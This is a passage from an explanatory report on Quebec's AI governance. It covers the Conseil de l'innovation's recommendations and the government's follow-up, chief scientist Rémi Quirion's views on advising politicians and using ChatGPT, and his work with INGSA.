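The link is clearest for the responsibility criteria, which have the same five dimensions in both documents. Other themes may also have contributed to the broader ideas. The last row is the most surprising, because the research workshop prioritized longer programmes over extra money, but the Conseil recommended only the money. A promise of seven years' funding would have constrained the government more than a general call to invest.

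### Objections and replies

The Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), one of Quebec's largest union federations, demanded a central role for workers. The Conseil had involved unions, since Gingras co-led the theme on employment and a CSN representative was one of the experts consulted on it. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy also recommended a rapid overhaul of labour law and social policy. They proposed a forum for ongoing discussions among employers, unions and other groups, under the province's existing labour-market commission.

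This reply is only partial. A forum lets workers comment on AI, but not stop an employer from introducing a system that monitors them or sets their schedules. Whether workers get that power depends on the details of labour law, which the Conseil left for later.

Another objection is that AI is too international for a province to regulate. Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar who was also among the experts consulted on the governance theme, answered it in *Policy Options* in September 2023. As Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy summarised his argument, Quebec can and should legislate under its powers over property, civil rights and local matters, while Ottawa can act under its power over trade. His argument shows that Quebec can legislate, but the province's small market still gives it limited leverage over foreign developers. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledged this practical problem and wanted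 Quebec's rules to fit with federal and international ones. They also wanted penalties to vary with company size, so that the rules would deter large technology firms without driving away start-ups.

The heads of three publicly funded organisations led the theme on funding. Of the 18 people listed as consulted on research, three worked for the FRQ and one for IVADO. The resulting chapter calls for more research funding, praises two FRQ programmes as models and lists IVADO and Scale AI among Quebec's research leaders.

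None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. People who run funding programmes know where those programmes fail, and the Conseil published the names of everyone involved. The conclusion may also be right, since the case for more safety research doesn't depend on who makes it. But a group like this was unlikely to recommend spending less or moving the money elsewhere. An economist or auditor with no stake in the budget would have made a useful fourth co-lead.

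### What the government did next

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wanted the government to create a temporary steering committee within three months to assign responsibility for each recommendation and set a timetable. They evidently saw a risk that otherwise no one would be responsible for the 37 recommendations.

The government has since concentrated on its own use of AI. Between 2024 and 2026, it introduced several measures for the public administration, including a requirement that public bodies declare their AI projects. This is a step towards the public register of government AI systems that the Conseil recommended, but the declarations help citizens only if the government publishes them. Rules for public bodies also don't cover the use of AI by banks or private employers.

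The framework law has made much less progress. By mid-2025, about a year and a half after receiving the report, the government had not tabled a bill. The federal AI bill, which Quebec's law was meant to complement, had died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Quebecers still had some protection, because the province's privacy law requires organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. That duty doesn't cover systems that only advise a human, and it sets no safety standards for powerful models. The federal bill's failure therefore strengthened the case for a Quebec law, while the province was putting its effort into rules for its own departments.

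## What Quirion has said about AI and advice to governments

Quirion has said far more in public about advising governments than about AI. His fullest account of the job is *I shaped this role as I went along*, a University Affairs interview from about June 2025, judging by the trip to the Basque Country he mentions. He discusses AI in only a few sentences, but his rules for dealing with politicians apply to any subject on which the evidence is incomplete.

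### How to advise a politician

When Quirion started in 2011, he had an office but no job description. He phoned colleagues in England, Australia and New Zealand to ask what they did when a politician called. They taught him to answer quickly, suggest ways forward and not get attached to the outcome. "You provide your opinion and then you move on," he said. He advised his successor to listen well, admit to not having all the answers and avoid pushing a personal agenda.

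He had already described the job in similar terms to French legislators on 7 December 2017, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). He said that a minister who phoned him often had to decide within hours, while academics were used to spending months on a report. He described his role as supplying evidence and making recommendations, and said the politicians made the decisions, with science as one consideration among several.

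He gave the legislators two examples. Researchers had found that people fishing in winter often used live grass carp, a very invasive species, as bait. The government followed his advice to ban live bait, despite the effect on tourism. In northern Quebec, he and his colleagues suggested that a logging company use a different forest road to protect migrating caribou. That proposal failed for economic reasons, and he accepted that as part of politics.

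Quirion's hardest moment came at the start of the pandemic, when the premier asked him what scientists knew about the virus. Quirion answered, "Nothing," and the premier replied that he couldn't say that at a press conference because people would panic.

An adviser on AI will sometimes have to admit ignorance too, for example about how many jobs a new system will replace, and will feel the same pressure to give a firmer answer. Admitting ignorance doesn't settle what to do. The government had to act on the virus before it had good data, so Quirion's habit of offering options was more useful than waiting for certainty.

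The comparison with the virus is limited because researchers learned more about the virus with each month of study, whereas AI developers replace their systems so often that a careful study may describe one that few people still use. Advisers therefore need to date their advice on AI and indicate what new evidence would change it. An adviser who moves on after answering may never go back to the minister when the facts change.

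Some scientific reviewers are stricter than Quirion about staying out of decisions. The International AI Safety Report summarises the evidence for policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Quirion did make recommendations, and he openly advocated for more research funding. He told University Affairs that Quebec spent 2.2% of its GDP on research, that the goal should be 3% and that decision-makers needed convincing.

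### His statements on AI

Quirion spoke about AI at the end of his presentation to the French hearing in December 2017. The legislators were about to hear from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament who was preparing proposals for a national AI strategy. Quirion credited Bengio's team with making Montreal an international centre for AI research. He said Element AI was hiring ten people with doctorates a week, most of them from outside Canada.

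He worried about keeping this talent, since Montreal had to compete with San Francisco, Boston and Seattle. Companies were also making students such good offers that some left university without finishing their degrees. He said AI would considerably change law, public safety and health, and that Quebec had to prepare future workers for it. The FRQ began planning its observatory on these effects the following March.

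Quirion said nothing about regulating AI, and he left for a meeting at the OECD before Villani's presentation. Villani had told him that Quebec's image had helped it attract money for AI. He deliberately caricatured Quebec as being as free as the United States and as ethical as Europe. Critics of Quebec's AI sector later made a similar point, though as a complaint rather than a compliment.

In autumn 2023, during the consultation on regulating AI, Quirion spoke on a panel at the Science and Technology in Society forum in Kyoto, an annual meeting of leaders from research, government and industry. He presented the positive and negative aspects of AI in education and research, according to the Scientifique en chef du Québec. The annual report for 2023–2024 doesn't list these aspects, so it is unclear which harms he had in mind or how serious he thought they were.

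During the same reporting year, he met Quebec's deputy ministers, the senior civil servants who run its departments. Their discussions included access to government data in the age of AI. Researchers studying how an algorithm affects hospital patients, for instance, need records that the government holds, and the patients have an interest in keeping those records private. Quirion's report gives the subject of the talks but not his position. The talks may still have mattered more than a conference panel, because deputy ministers can change how their departments share data.

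In 2024–2025, Quirion's office helped organise 18 webinars on climate change, AI and disinformation, with nearly 3,600 participants, according to the Scientifique en chef du Québec. About 89% of participants came from Quebec's public administration.

In May 2024, Quirion wrote the introduction to *The Transformation Imperative*, a collection of essays for INGSA's conference in Kigali edited by Allen, Mills and colleagues (2024). He mentioned "our inevitable plunge into AI-assisted evidence development" and called for an appropriate balance of enthusiasm and scepticism. Calling the plunge inevitable leaves advisers to decide only how to use AI, not whether to use it. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues objected to the same attitude in OBVIA's publications. Quirion also complained in the introduction that algorithmic social media had made science advisers' work harder.

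In October 2025, Quirion returned to the Kyoto forum, which drew more than 1,500 people from over 80 countries and had AI as its main theme. He chaired a session on what societies need to make AI accessible everywhere and its benefits much greater than its possible harms. In his trip report, published in the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Divulgation des renseignements relatifs aux dépenses*, he praises the level of discussion but gives none of the speakers' conclusions.

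His other trip reports from 2025 mostly present AI as a promising field for research partnerships, alongside subjects such as quantum technology and the Arctic. After visiting Barcelona's supercomputing centre, however, he suggested that Mila, IVADO and Scale AI could work with the centre, including on the societal effects of these technologies.

### ChatGPT in the adviser's office

University Affairs asked Quirion what the chief scientist's role should look like in 10 or 15 years. He replied that it should include AI tools like ChatGPT, which he already found useful for basic information on unfamiliar subjects. He said that advisers had to check the output and that AI could not replace the human connection that keeps elected officials' trust.

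One weakness in his first claim is that people are worst at spotting mistakes in subjects they don't know. Checking a summary also catches errors more reliably than omissions. An adviser can look up a cited study in a few minutes, but someone has to know the field or repeat the search to discover that the tool left out an important one.

Quirion had a way around this, although he didn't mention it in the interview. He told the French legislators in 2017 that the members of his three boards, about 15 on each, helped him answer questions quickly. A chief scientist with that many experts available can ask one of them to read a draft. Quebec now has science advisers in about a dozen municipalities, and an adviser in a small town probably has fewer people to ask.

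Language is another problem for a French-speaking government that uses research published in English. Allen and colleagues reported initial findings from an INGSA project on language and science advice in Europe. Translation tools had improved, but concepts such as "risk" and "uncertainty" were still hard to translate accurately in context, and they warned that the resulting differences could affect people's judgements. A summary could therefore be factually correct but make a danger sound larger or smaller than it is.

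Experiments could show whether AI still saves advisers time after they have checked its work. Researchers could give advisers the same questions and deadline, let half of them use AI, and have specialists count the errors and omissions. Quirion cited no such test. The speakers on AI at Kigali predicted that future tools would speed up reviews of evidence and free experts for harder analysis. AI has improved since then, so its drafts are probably better, though advisers may also check them less carefully. Quirion's advice is a sensible precaution, but he gave no evidence that checking is enough.

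Some older research supports his second claim. A large 2014 review, mentioned in the library on INGSA's *Reports* page, found that relational factors were among the most frequent influences on whether policymakers use research. Quirion's experience also fits the claim. He served under 12 or 13 ministers in 14 years and had to rebuild trust with each one.

The 2014 review predates ChatGPT, however, so it cannot show whether politicians will still phone an adviser when their staff can get an answer from ChatGPT in seconds. Quebec's legislature took an early interest in such tools. In December 2023, Houle, Lanouette and Boucher-Lafleur published *L'intelligence artificielle générative à la Bibliothèque de l'Assemblée nationale*, a case study of how the legislature's library might use ChatGPT.

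AI could weaken the human connection even if politicians never trust it as much as a person. A ministerial aide who gets an adequate answer from a chatbot has no reason to call the chief scientist, and the two may then hardly know each other when a crisis comes. Quirion was able to tell the premier "Nothing" partly because they were in the same meeting. He is probably right that politicians need this connection, but too confident that they will keep seeking it.

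### INGSA's work under his presidency

Quirion co-chaired INGSA's fifth international conference, held in Kigali on 1 and 2 May 2024. According to *Rwanda hosts INGSA2024*, by Rwanda's Ministry of Education, it was the network's first in the global South and drew more than 300 delegates from almost 65 countries. He spoke on two panels, one on defining research excellence and the other on inclusive policies. Four other people, from the United Kingdom, Uganda, Denmark and Zimbabwe, led the session on a framework for using AI in policymaking.

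The conference produced several statements on AI, which came from different people:

| Who | Where | View of AI in science advice |
|---|---|---|
| Quirion | Introduction to the essays | Its use is inevitable and calls for both enthusiasm and scepticism |
| INGSA staff | Editors' foreword | It will "revolutionise our practice", but with what safeguards? |
| Organisers of the AI session | Session description | It could greatly improve advice if advisers and institutions write guidelines |

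In the session description, the most detailed of the three, the organisers expected universities and technology companies to provide the technical knowledge, but thought only governments could meet the demand for governance, transparency and accountability. According to INGSA (2024), advice had to remain scientifically credible, politically legitimate and relevant to policymakers, and this would affect both how AI tools were designed and what material went into them.

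INGSA attributes the content of its conference recordings to the individual speakers, so none of this is official INGSA policy on AI. It repeated this attribution after a speaker in another session announced a training centre in Kigali and claimed support from people and organisations that INGSA later learned had not given it.

In September 2024, the FRQ and INGSA signed a partnership agreement in New York with the UN Secretary-General's office and the United Nations University. The agreement covers a joint programme on science and diplomacy, connected with the UN's Summit of the Future. The summit also produced the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the panel, which is separate from INGSA, in August 2025 with 40 experts. The OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes it as the first global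 scientific body on AI.

INGSA's European chapter held its first conference on 31 March and 1 April 2025 in Oxford. Quirion gave the opening speech and presented the network's models from other regions. The main sessions were about trust, cooperation between generations of researchers, and the security of knowledge. In September 2025, Quirion joined a meeting of the G20's chief scientists in Pretoria. The other speakers on his panel focused on the UN, UNESCO and the European Union, while he argued for science advice to towns and local governments. His report on the meeting doesn't mention AI.

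INGSA has also published little on AI, and its library lists no INGSA report devoted to the subject. The closest are a 2018 report on digital wellbeing and a 2019 guide to data science, written with the charity Sense about Science and the publisher Elsevier. Both came out before Quirion became president. Much of INGSA's recent news is about regional training, including a workshop to help Malaysian food vendors use less plastic. This is a defensible priority for a network that wants to build up science advice in poorer countries, but governments that want detailed guidance on AI will have to look elsewhere, at least until INGSA's next congress, in Malaysia in 2027.

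### Catastrophic risk, a pause and binding rules

Quirion expressed no view on catastrophic risks from AI, a pause in its development or binding rules for AI companies in the speeches, interviews and reports described above. He also discussed AI on Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, in 2023–2024, and may have given his views on these subjects there.

Quirion told the French legislators that the government only sometimes published his opinions, so ministers may have heard views that the public has not. His public silence therefore isn't evidence of indifference, opposition to regulation or private alarm.

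Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy proposed a framework law, but their report gives the Conseil's position, not Quirion's. When French legislators asked him about controversial subjects such as pesticides, Quirion said he generally gave nuanced opinions and left the final decision to the politicians.
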